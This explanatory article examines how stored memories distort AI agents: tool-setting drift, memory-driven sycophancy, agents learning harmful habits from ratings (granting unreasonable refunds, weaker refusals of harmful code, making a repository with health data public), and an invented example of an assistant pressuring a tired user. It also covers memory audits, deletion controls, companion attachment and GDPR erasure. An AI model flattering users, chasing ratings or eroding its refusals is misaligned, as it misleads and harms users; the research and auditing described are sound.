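*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a benchmark called MEMDRIFT. In each of its 105 scenarios, an agent has to call a software tool to complete a professional task, such as merging a large product catalogue. The agent must choose at least one setting that matters, such as whether to validate the data quickly or comprehensively. The agent's memory includes five or six details from the user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels.

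The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral ones, and with memories that all showed one trait: impatience, frugality, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk or self-reliance. They measured the share of critical settings that became worse than they were with no memories. The neutral memories served as a control, since any extra text can change a model's output. Across eight models, the share was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones.

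These figures don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use, because a program refined each scenario over four attempts to get as much drift as possible from GPT-5.2, and it could see the task when it wrote the memories. With memories that showed the same trait but were written for a different task, the excess drift over neutral memories fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. Matching the memories to the task therefore accounted for more than half of GPT-5.4's excess drift and about a seventh of Gemini's.

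Settings in real software are just as exposed. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 with settings that a personal trait might influence. They then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a user who was relaxed about risk led the agent to make a code repository public even though it held code covered by US health privacy law.

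In one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to act on the trait. Shifting the activity back restored the right setting in 49 of the 66 calls that had drifted. A note like "she hates queues" apparently affects the model much as an order to hurry would. Memory software can strengthen this effect if it drops the personal context when shortening a story into a note, for example by recording "prefers speed" without mentioning the queue.

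The same thing happens in conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a question along with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. The memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model. This test is also demanding, because the researchers searched for questions that caused failures and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong.

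### Different reasons for a plausible answer

Advice on whether to report a colleague cannot be checked against a correct answer the way a software setting can, so *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the models' reasoning instead. It used 422 open-ended questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. Each model answered first without memory, and then again with a short statement about one of ten user attributes, such as age, occupation or disability.

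Another model labelled each step of the reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to. The four main kinds are social, practical, protective and personal, divided into 11 narrower ones. One of the two drift scores aligns the two sequences of labels as well as possible, and then calculates:

drift = mismatched pairs in the best alignment ÷ number of steps in the longer sequence

Suppose the agent's five reasoning steps without memory are protective, protective, practical, social, and practical. With memory, they are protective, personal, practical, personal, and practical. Two of the five steps have no match, so the drift is 2/5, or 0.4.

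A model's answers drift somewhat even when it is asked the same question twice, so Fang and colleagues report effect sizes that compare the extra drift with this ordinary variation. In all four models, every attribute raised drift above the ordinary level, with effect sizes of about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Meaningless filler text had no significant effect in the two models used to validate the method. Being transgender and having a disability usually had among the strongest effects.

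DRIFTLENS measures stated reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that the advice was worse. Human raters found the affected answers less helpful and more distracted, but Fang and colleagues treat the scores as a signal for further checks, not as evidence of harm.

They also trained three small models to resist the irrelevant statements. Drift fell from 0.242 to 0.204 in the best version of Qwen3-4B and from 0.309 to 0.186 in the best version of Gemma 2 2B. But that Qwen version's score for strict instruction-following also fell, from 52.9% to 46.8%. No training method worked best for all three models, and larger models may respond differently.

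### Notes that reward agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Memory can prolong it, because an opinion the user gave in March can influence the agent's answer in July, even if the question doesn't mention that opinion.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, took questions with agreed answers and simulated an earlier conversation in which the user defended a wrong one. They looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with no history, and counted how often it switched to the user's answer once it had some. GPT-5.2's results were:

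| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar jump on moral questions, from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

On the moral questions, an average of 1.3 memories from Mem0, totalling 47 tokens, was enough to cause this. The full conversation also included the assistant's side, whereas Mem0's notes came mainly from what the user said. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user then conceded the point, the rate fell to 6.9%, because the concession came from the user.

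Bensal and colleagues cut Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 20.3% by making it process the assistant's messages as well. This crude method often recorded the mistake and its correction as one contradictory belief held by the user. A prose summary that kept the two sides apart lowered the rate to 12.8%. These tests ran in March 2026, before Mem0's April redesign began storing the agent's own statements, so the current version may do better.

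A note about a disputed belief should therefore include the reply: "User thinks antibiotics cure colds. Assistant explained that they don't work on viruses."

An agent can also treat a user's preference as evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that ranks a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. On the benchmark's factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3% without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven memory systems. Better search would fix only some of the errors in the benchmark, because in three systems examined with a smaller model, 61 to 62% of errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory.

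### Past choices as precedent

Xiong and colleagues found that agents copy their past work. An agent that does this often relies on a rating to tell which work was good, and a rating can reward the wrong thing.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes caused by an agent's own efforts to improve. They ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved steadily until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then connected refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The stored record of the refund and its rating was accurate.

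The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In about 72% of cases on average, seven models chose the action that had succeeded in the past, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. They never did so without the history. In one case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

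Learned habits can also weaken a model's refusals. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised its strategies over three rounds of fixing software problems. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A single lucky result can start a bad habit because the agent rarely sees what would have happened otherwise. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites an argument that one agent's experience gives it nothing to compare against, so it can't tell chance from a real cause. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported in 1988 that people make the same mistake, judging decisions by how they turn out. A stored lesson should at least include how many times the agent has tried the action and whether it has tried anything else.

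### Projections from simulated agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports larger and more general figures. When systems of several agents drift, their task success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and the drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

These are projections from 847 simulated workflows, based on assumptions about how agents behave and drift, not measurements of deployed agents. The small p-values Rath reports show only that the simulated groups differ from each other. Lam and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper when they warn that agents may reinforce poor ways of working. The misevolution experiments are better evidence for that warning because real models produced the behaviour, even though the users and histories were artificial.

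### Why warnings and filters fall short

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant memories. Another is to filter them out before the model sees them. The table compares several attempts. The first column measures different failures in different rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Harmful influence, before and after | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
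| Instruction to ignore irrelevant memories (Dabas and colleagues, GPT-5.4) | 0.50 to 0.33; 0.07 with neutral memories | Not reported |
| Instruction to treat memories as references only (Shao and colleagues) | 71.8% to 51.4% | Not reported |
| Warning that memories may be misconceptions (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Strict similarity threshold (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 88% to 14% for sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
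| Filtering by a second model (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 31% for unrelated memories | The same failure rose from 19% to 27% |
| Summary of both sides of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |

Warnings help but leave much of the effect in place, and they can make the agent too cautious. Xiang and colleagues found that a general warning improved results by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with evidence and the model had the whole conversation, but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed the user's preferences. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average scores by 10 to 28 points, apparently because the model justified the answer that memory had already shaped.

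Filters have trouble judging indirect relevance. A filter that Dabas and colleagues tested removed every biased memory from MEMDRIFT, where the private details are never relevant to the task. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet.

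The summary, which changes what the system writes down, did best. But Bensal and colleagues built no way to update the summaries, so old and new claims would pile up over a long history. A designer who keeps separate notes can't rely on any of these remedies alone and needs to find out which notes are causing the harm.

### Running the probe audit

A probe is a fixed test case with a known right answer, and stored notes should make no difference to how the agent answers it. The audit runs the same probes with different parts of the agent's memory removed and compares the answers.

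1. Write the probes and agree on the right answers before running anything. Each probe should contain every fact and rule that the agent needs, so that an agent without memory isn't at a disadvantage. Include factual questions on which the user has a mistaken opinion, software settings that a trait might influence, requests that the agent should refuse, and cases that resemble a past exception.
2. Write a smaller set of control tasks for which memory should help. Without them, deleting everything would look like the best solution.
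3. Copy the memory store and turn off writing. Otherwise, the agent will save notes about the probes.
4. Run every probe in a new session with all the notes, with none, and with neutral notes of about the same length. Keep the model and its instructions the same throughout.
5. Sort the notes into groups by what they are about, and run the probes again with one group removed at a time.
6. Split the group that matters most, and repeat until only a few notes remain.

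Another useful probe, suggested by *OP-Bench* (2026), is to ask the agent about a plausible event that isn't in the store. If the agent claims to remember the event, it is agreeing with the user about what its own memory contains.

### Tracing thirty extra answers

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant has worked for the owner of a small firm for a year. An auditor gives it 200 probes, such as an invoice from a known supplier with new bank details. The right answer there is to query the invoice before paying. There are also 50 control tasks that depend on the owner's real preferences. The results in this invented example are:

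| Notes available | Wrong answers to probes (of 200) | Control tasks done right (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 46 |
| None | 8 | 11 |
| Neutral notes only | 10 | 11 |
| All except her personal habits | 34 | 41 |
| All except her opinions of suppliers | 36 | 45 |
| All except what pleased or annoyed her | 15 | 44 |
| All except past payment decisions | 31 | 40 |
| All except standing rules | 45 | 33 |

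With memory, 19% of the answers are wrong, compared with 4% without it. That is 30 more wrong answers, an increase of 15 percentage points (95% interval roughly 9 to 21). Neutral notes add only two wrong answers, so the amount of text isn't the cause.

Removing the notes on what pleased or annoyed the owner eliminates 23 of the 30 extra errors, but the agent fails two more control tasks. Changes of two or four answers could easily be due to chance. Removing the standing rules increases the errors, so those rules probably prevent some of the errors that other notes cause. The changes don't have to add up to 30, because notes can repeat or counteract each other.

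The group contains 12 notes. The auditor removes half of them at a time and ends up with three:

- "Pleased when I paid Hartley's the same day without checking back."
- "Annoyed by a question about a £40 receipt."
- "Gives quick answers the best ratings."

All three notes are true, and none is an instruction to ignore changed bank details. Removing only these three reduces the errors to 16. When the memory contains only these three, the agent makes 29 errors, so they can cause most of the problem by themselves.

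Removing one group at a time can miss a harmful lesson that appears in two groups, because removing either group leaves the other in place and both look harmless. The second test also guards against this. If clearing the whole store helps but removing any single group doesn't, the auditor should test each group alone or remove groups in pairs.

The auditor should then repeat the comparison with new probes. The auditor used the original probes to pick these three notes out of many, so those probes probably exaggerate the benefit of removing the notes. The eight rows of the table already take 2,000 sessions, too many to run every night. A better schedule is to run all the probes after a large consolidation or a change of model, and a few dozen every week.

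### What to purge, limit or restart

The auditor should purge a note if its lesson shouldn't guide the agent anywhere, as with the one about quick answers and ratings. The ratings will still be in the transcripts after the auditor deletes the note, so the next consolidation pass could write it again. To prevent this, the program that consolidates the notes also needs an instruction not to derive payment rules from ratings, or a list of lessons that a reviewer has rejected.

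A note that is useful for some tasks should be available only for those tasks. "Takes the cheapest flight" belongs in a file that the agent opens when it books travel, not in preloaded memory, where it would also be present when the agent chooses a backup plan. Sorting notes into files is cruder than having a model judge each note's relevance, but it's predictable and easy to check.

Restarting from a baseline makes sense when the errors are spread over many groups, when the lineage is too incomplete to trace what came from a bad note, or when the agent has rewritten its own standing instructions. The baseline should be the last saved version of the store that passed the probes. The operator can then add back confirmed facts and rules one group at a time, running the probes after each. Rath also proposes resets, which clear the accumulated context and return to the original prompts, but the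 evidence that they help comes from the same simulation that showed the drift.

Restoring an agent's original instructions may not restore its original behaviour if it keeps the memories it formed in the meantime. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment to test this. An agent first works under an edited description of itself that favours quick, decisive answers, and collects memories from users who reward speed. The experimenter then restores the original, more careful description but keeps the memories, and compares the agent with one that never changed. An operator can run the same comparison before deciding whether the memories need to be deleted too.

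A restart also removes corrections that keep the agent from repeating old mistakes, and users may be attached to the agent they know. A restart should therefore follow an attempt to find the notes responsible, unless the agent is doing serious harm in the meantime.

### When the user wanted the change

One objection is that memory is supposed to change what the agent does. If the owner dislikes questions about small receipts, an assistant that asks fewer of them has learned something. Calling that change drift would treat the first day's behaviour as permanently correct.

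The size of the change a note causes in an agent's answers doesn't show whether the note is harmful, because the same mechanism spreads both mistakes and corrections. Bensal and colleagues also ran their test with users who were right, and the correct memories turned a model's wrong answers into right ones in 72 to 87% of moral questions.

High ratings from the user don't prove that a change was welcome either. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) argues that such a feedback loop doesn't simply produce a system that the user likes, because the system comes to rely more on its own earlier conclusions about the user and less on the current message. Yao offers no data, but illustrates the problem with an invented example in which a tired user repeatedly refuses to write a report. The assistant remembers how much the job matters to the user and treats each refusal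 as a request for an easier way to finish. The user gives in, and afterwards feels proud and trusts the assistant more.

A better test is who authorised the change. If the owner says, "Stop asking me about receipts under £50," the agent has learned a rule that she chose. If it infers from her annoyance over one receipt that it should query fewer invoices, she hasn't authorised that change. And if her business partner must approve large payments, she can't waive that rule on her own. A user can ask for a gentler explanation of a medical fact, but no one can authorise the agent to misstate it.

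AI companies' published behaviour documents make similar distinctions. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, users can change some defaults, such as by asking for blunter feedback, but Claude's values should stay the same when its tone changes. Claude also shouldn't flatter users, or alter its own values or instructions in ways that the people it answers to would prohibit. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, with the company's own rules above those of developers and users. It also rules out changing the facts in an answer just to agree with the user. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with Mem0 show that models from both companies can fall well short of these standards.

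The agent should ask for permission when a lesson would reduce its checks, widen what it does without approval or affect someone other than the user. It doesn't need to ask about changes like writing shorter paragraphs, since approving every adjustment would be tiresome. The bookkeeping assistant could ask, "Should I stop asking about receipts under £50? I'd still query new bank details." If the owner agrees, the assistant can replace the note about her annoyance with her answer, including the date and the limit.

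## Preserving continuity and giving users control

Clearing an agent's memory forces the user, at minimum, to explain things again. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one ChatGPT user had treated an explicit list of saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer". The user found it very disruptive when OpenAI switched to a summary that the system rewrites over time. Even if the summary holds most of the same facts, users can't rely on a line staying as they wrote it.

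Resetting an agent's memory does more damage when it erases a commitment the user is relying on. Suppose an assistant agrees to cancel a user's free trial on the 20th, so she stops keeping track of the date. If she resets its memory on the 15th, the assistant won't cancel the trial, and she will find out when the company charges her card.

Shared memory is part of what people pay for in companion products, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), participants associated good recall with immersion and a sense of shared experience. One praised a companion for asking whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet, because the question followed up on something they had been doing together. Participants in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said they told their companions more over time, and one worried that the conversations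 might be lost.

### The Replika update of 2023

Replika, a companion app, provides the most detailed evidence of what happens when a companion changes. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority intervened over minors' access to sexual content. Companions that had flirted the day before replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

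De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, first measured how attached users were. They recruited 101 people from Reddit communities about Replika, who rated their relationship with it above one with a close friend and below one with a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app or car, so the mourning scores seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a useful product. Both samples came from fan communities and probably overstate how attached the average user is.

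The researchers then analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the update to 141 per day after it, or from about a quarter of all posts to 38%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. People may post more when they are upset, so this doesn't show that five times as many users were unwell. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 40 of them, the writer was sad about having lost the companion altogether.

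To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that nothing had changed, and others read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version.

| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |
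| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Offering users a way back to the old version reduced mourning, but left it well above the level with no change. When nothing had changed, the offer made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. In another experiment, an improvement also caused mourning if it harmed the relationship. Users' mourning score was 40 when the new version could talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once, compared with 21 when it only understood language better.

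None of these studies tested memory loss. Luka changed how the companions behaved, and the imagined companion turned cold without forgetting anything. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people judged that changes in someone's morality or personality disrupt identity more than changes in memory do. If that holds for companions, one that forgets last month but keeps its manner will seem more like itself than one that remembers everything but has become distant. A third imagined update in the experiment, in which the companion forgets everything but is otherwise the same, would test this directly.

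### A new model with the old memories

Something closer to the second case happened in August 2025, when OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Changing the model doesn't by itself delete a user's stored memories, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users called the successors "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users.

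*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). Many others objected because they had built their work around GPT-4o, or because OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. One wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which analysed a much larger collection of posts, identified the handling of the transition as a separate theme, covering notice periods, the pace of retirement and replacement options.

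*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared Reddit posts about the Replika update and the switch to GPT-5. It found more sadness after the Replika update, and more talk of having lost the companion's persona completely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health. An operator who plans to reset an agent or change its model should therefore expect the worst reactions from people who use it for company, and should check that the new version keeps the old one's manner as well as its notes.

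### When being remembered is unwelcome

In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes asking a chatbot to simulate some investments for fun. When Grush asked about real investments almost six months later, the chatbot reported how much one of the imaginary stocks had gained. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* objected when companions went back to experiences the participants considered resolved, or brought personal information into an unrelated task.

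Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 adults in the United States who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers recruited only people who had experienced this, so the study can't show how common it is. They sorted the unwanted memories into 15 categories, including some that privacy laws don't usually list, such as harsh opinions of oneself and tensions with friends. The same subject could be harmless or sensitive depending on the detail. For example, someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job.

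Telling people to share less wouldn't solve this. Some participants had to tell the AI about a legal problem or a relationship to get help with it. Others had written to it while distressed, short of sleep or drunk.

Many participants also didn't know what the system had stored. Some found out only afterwards that it had kept a remark. After deleting something, people wondered whether it was "truly gone", and a few deleted the same thing repeatedly. Others did nothing because they assumed nothing would work. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated a chatbot lower when it had a memory they couldn't see, and higher when the memory was visible.

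### Memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Users are understandably confused, because the same action has different effects in different products. The comparison below covers personal accounts in late 2026 and relies mainly on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the privacy answers published with it, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

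| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves or uses | With Memory on, details from chats, files and connected apps | Saves adults' chats by default; with Memory on, uses them to personalise answers, including sensitive details | Memory is on by default, but leaves out health, beliefs and other sensitive topics unless the user opts in |
| What the user can see | A summary that can leave out details and sources | An editable summary, separate from the chats and apps behind it | A list of everything in memory, separate from past chats |
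| After the user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers | Memories made from it remain |
| How long removal takes | The chat disappears at once; OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | Google aims to hide the chat at once, then deletes it from storage; chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Edits apply from the next conversation; the page gives no deadline for removal from Anthropic's systems |
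| Temporary chats | Can use existing memories but create none; OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days | Gemini doesn't use them to personalise later chats; Google keeps them for 72 hours | Stay out of memory and chat history |

A temporary chat protects users only if they think to use it in time. ChatGPT users must choose it before the conversation begins. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that saving the chat later turns it into a regular one that memory can use. Claude also lets users turn memory off for a single chat before the first message, but that chat stays in the history, and Claude can still find it in a later search.

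Removing one fact can take several steps. If Gemini learned something from a connected app such as Gmail, Google tells users to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in whichever source is left. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini to remove the fact that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could no longer say how many cats there were, but it remembered that Ellis had changed something about cats.

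The rules for deleting memories also change. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation removed its contents from memory within 24 hours. Under the new one, the memories stay, so a user who still follows the old rule will leave behind information she meant to delete. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that an organisation turning memory off would permanently delete every member's memories. By late November, turning it off kept them. This prevented an administrator from erasing months of work with one switch, but members couldn't view or delete their own entries, including information about themselves, until somebody turned memory back on.

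### The report that a summary lasts 30 days longer

In November 2026, the news site GCN published *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). According to its headline, the memory summary built from a ChatGPT conversation "can survive for 30 more days" after the user deletes the conversation, but the OpenAI help pages the article relies on don't support this.

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It may also keep information drawn from past chats for up to 30 days after the user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same maximum period for permanently deleting a chat. None of these periods limits how long a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, because the memory stays until somebody deletes it.

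Rojas quotes OpenAI correctly in the article and advises readers to delete both the chat and the memory. The headline understates the problem, because someone who read only the headline might wait a month and assume the memory was gone.

### Responding to a request to forget

Suppose a user deletes a chat about a breakup. She might want the assistant to forget the whole subject, or she might just be tidying her list of chats. A fixed rule will be wrong in one of these cases, but an assistant that records which chat each memory came from can ask: "I saved two memories from this chat. Should I delete them too?" It should show her both memories, and it doesn't need to ask if it saved none from the chat.

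The assistant should infer whether to bring up a memory, because asking every time would be tedious and a wrong guess is easy to correct. It should ask before deleting a memory, since that mistake may not be easy to correct. *Before Bringing It Up* treats a user's attempts to close or redirect a conversation as evidence of what an AI companion should leave alone later. Its proposed method, Reconsider, puts each memory through five checks in order. Doing well on one check can't make up for failing another, so a highly relevant memory can still be wrong for the moment.

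Some people want an agent to stop mentioning a memory without deleting it. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) suggested a setting that blocks a memory for a while and lets the user bring it back, since what someone can bear to hear about changes over time. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" does part of this by making references less likely while leaving the source in place. But a system has to keep a record of a subject to avoid it, so blocking is a poor choice for someone hiding a breakup from another person with access to the account.

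The confirmation should describe what the system did. Several of Xu and colleagues' participants wanted explicit confirmation that forgetting had happened, but "I've forgotten that" would be false from an assistant that can still search the chat. For a product that works like ChatGPT, the wording could be:

| What the system did | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| Made the subject less likely to come up | "I'll try not to bring this up. It's still saved." |
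| Deleted the memory only | "I've deleted the saved memory. The chat where you told me is still in your history." |
| Deleted the memory and the chat | "I've removed both from your account. Copies may stay on our systems for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it." |

Before memories are permanently deleted, the assistant should list them, starting with any promises it hasn't yet kept. Claude has separate settings for pausing memory, which keeps everything, and resetting it, which is permanent. Turning off Claude's setting for sensitive topics also deletes the sensitive memories it has already saved, and turning the setting on again doesn't restore them. A setting like that needs the same warning as a delete button. Letting users export their memories also helps. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system, it let them download their old memories until 9 September 2026 and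 paste back anything that was missing.

A grace period helps users who delete something by mistake only if they can restore it. OpenAI may hold a deleted ChatGPT chat for another 30 days, but neither the user nor the company's support staff can restore it. A restore button would solve this problem, but it would also let a partner who picks up the user's phone recover deleted chats. The app could let users choose between "Delete now" and "Delete in seven days".

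### Keeping everything or expiring by default

These controls all require the user to act. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet law, argued in *Delete* (2009) that keeping information by default is the problem. For most of history, people forgot things without trying and had to work to preserve them, but cheap storage and search have reversed this. Old information can then resurface without the context that explained it, and whoever holds the records gains power over the people they describe. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they save something, partly so that they would think about how long they need it.

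Some products already delete old data by default. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Xu and colleagues built a much stricter system called Fence, which checks conversations for the 15 kinds of information in their study. If it finds any, it keeps the conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user relaxes the rule. Fifteen people tried Fence alongside ordinary memory settings and found it more usable and trustworthy. All of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they were a receptive group.

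One argument for letting users keep everything is that the history is theirs. People keep letters and diaries for decades without justifying each page, and nobody can tell in advance which conversation will matter. Users can't recover a memory once it has expired, whereas they can ignore one they don't need. For someone attached to an AI companion, automatic expiry would also mean losing the early months of the relationship to an arbitrary time limit set by a company.

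A partial answer is to let the user keep everything in an archive that the agent searches only when she asks. That would have spared Grush the imaginary stock, but an archive can still leak, and it can still contain private information about other people, such as a sister's divorce. Also, not everyone whose chats are still there chose to keep them. People who wrote while drunk or distressed hadn't decided whether those chats should be kept into the following year.

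The strongest objection to expiry is that an agent could forget a user's penicillin allergy. Fence protects all 15 categories at first, including health, so a conversation about the allergy would probably be gone the next day. Claude also leaves health out of memory by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something users might want to opt in to saving. Claude offers that choice in chat only the first time it declines to save something sensitive. If that first subject is a breakup, the user may well decline, and Claude won't ask again when she mentions penicillin. Asking separately about facts that affect safety would fix this without saving the breakup.

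It is therefore reasonable for conversations, and anything the agent inferred without being asked, to expire by default, but not for what the user deliberately told the agent to keep. Google already makes this distinction in Gemini, where saved instructions stay until the user deletes them. A companion app should go further and ask new users what they want to happen to old conversations, then remind them before the first ones expire so they can still change their minds.

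## Handling an erasure request under privacy law

An organisation that receives an erasure request must either delete the data or give a lawful reason for keeping it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the procedure, and the UK kept almost the same rules after leaving the EU.

Suppose the user who gave up meat before her surgery lives in Dublin, and a company there runs the assistant. On 3 March, after the operation, she emails the company: "Please delete everything you have about my operation." She doesn't have to mention the GDPR or fill in a form, so whoever opens the email has to recognise it as an erasure request. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy authorities, reports in *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that untrained staff can miss such requests.

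### Who has to answer

The duty to erase falls on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. A company that decides what its assistant remembers about consumers is normally the controller. If a clinic uses an agent to answer patients and rents the memory store from a software firm, the clinic is the controller. The firm is usually a processor, which handles data on the clinic's instructions and must help the clinic comply.

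*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish privacy authority (AEPD), points out that a provider may also use the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a language model. The provider is then a controller for that use, and the patient may need to write to both organisations. Neither can pass the duty on to the agent because agents are not legal entities, as *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK regulator (ICO), explains.

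The GDPR exempts a person's purely personal or household activities. Someone who runs an agent on her own laptop to keep track of her friends' birthdays doesn't have to answer erasure requests from them. She loses the exemption if she uses the agent for work with her consulting clients or has it publish its notes on an open website. The exemption covers only her. The GDPR's preamble makes clear that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, so the Dublin company can't refuse a request on the grounds that the user talked to its assistant at home.

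### Finding a ground for deletion

The right to erasure is not absolute. Article 17(1) lists six grounds, and the user needs only one of them.

| Ground | Example from an agent's memory |
|---|---|
| The purpose no longer requires the data | A temporary diet, after the surgery |
| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | Health details that a user had opted in to saving |
| The person successfully objects | A profile that the company can't justify keeping |
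| The organisation used the data unlawfully | An illness that the agent inferred without a legal basis |
| Another law requires deletion | A job applicant's file, after a legal time limit |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | Chats that an adult had with a companion app at the age of 12 |

The first ground applies to the diet note. Information about the surgery is health data, one of the GDPR's special categories, and a consumer assistant will usually need explicit consent to store it. The user withdraws that consent in the email, so the second ground applies too.

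The company then has to check the five exceptions in Article 17(3), which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each exception lets the company keep only the data it needs for that purpose. If the company charged the user a booking fee, tax law may require it to keep the invoice, but the invoice doesn't need to mention her operation.

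The EDPB found that some organisations apply exceptions without looking at the individual request. One applied its longest retention period to all its data. Most of the organisations either rarely rejected requests or rejected more than half of them. The authorities that took enforcement action found most refusals justified, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove abuse.

### The deadline and the restaurant

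Under Article 12(3), the company must act without undue delay and within one month, here by 3 April. If the request is complex, or the company has received many requests, it can take two more months, but it must still tell the user about the extension, with reasons, by 3 April. If it refuses, it must tell her by the same date why it refused and that she can complain to a privacy authority or go to court.

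Under Article 19, the company must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the assistant mentioned the surgery when it booked the restaurant, the company has to notify the restaurant. The user can also ask for a list of the recipients.

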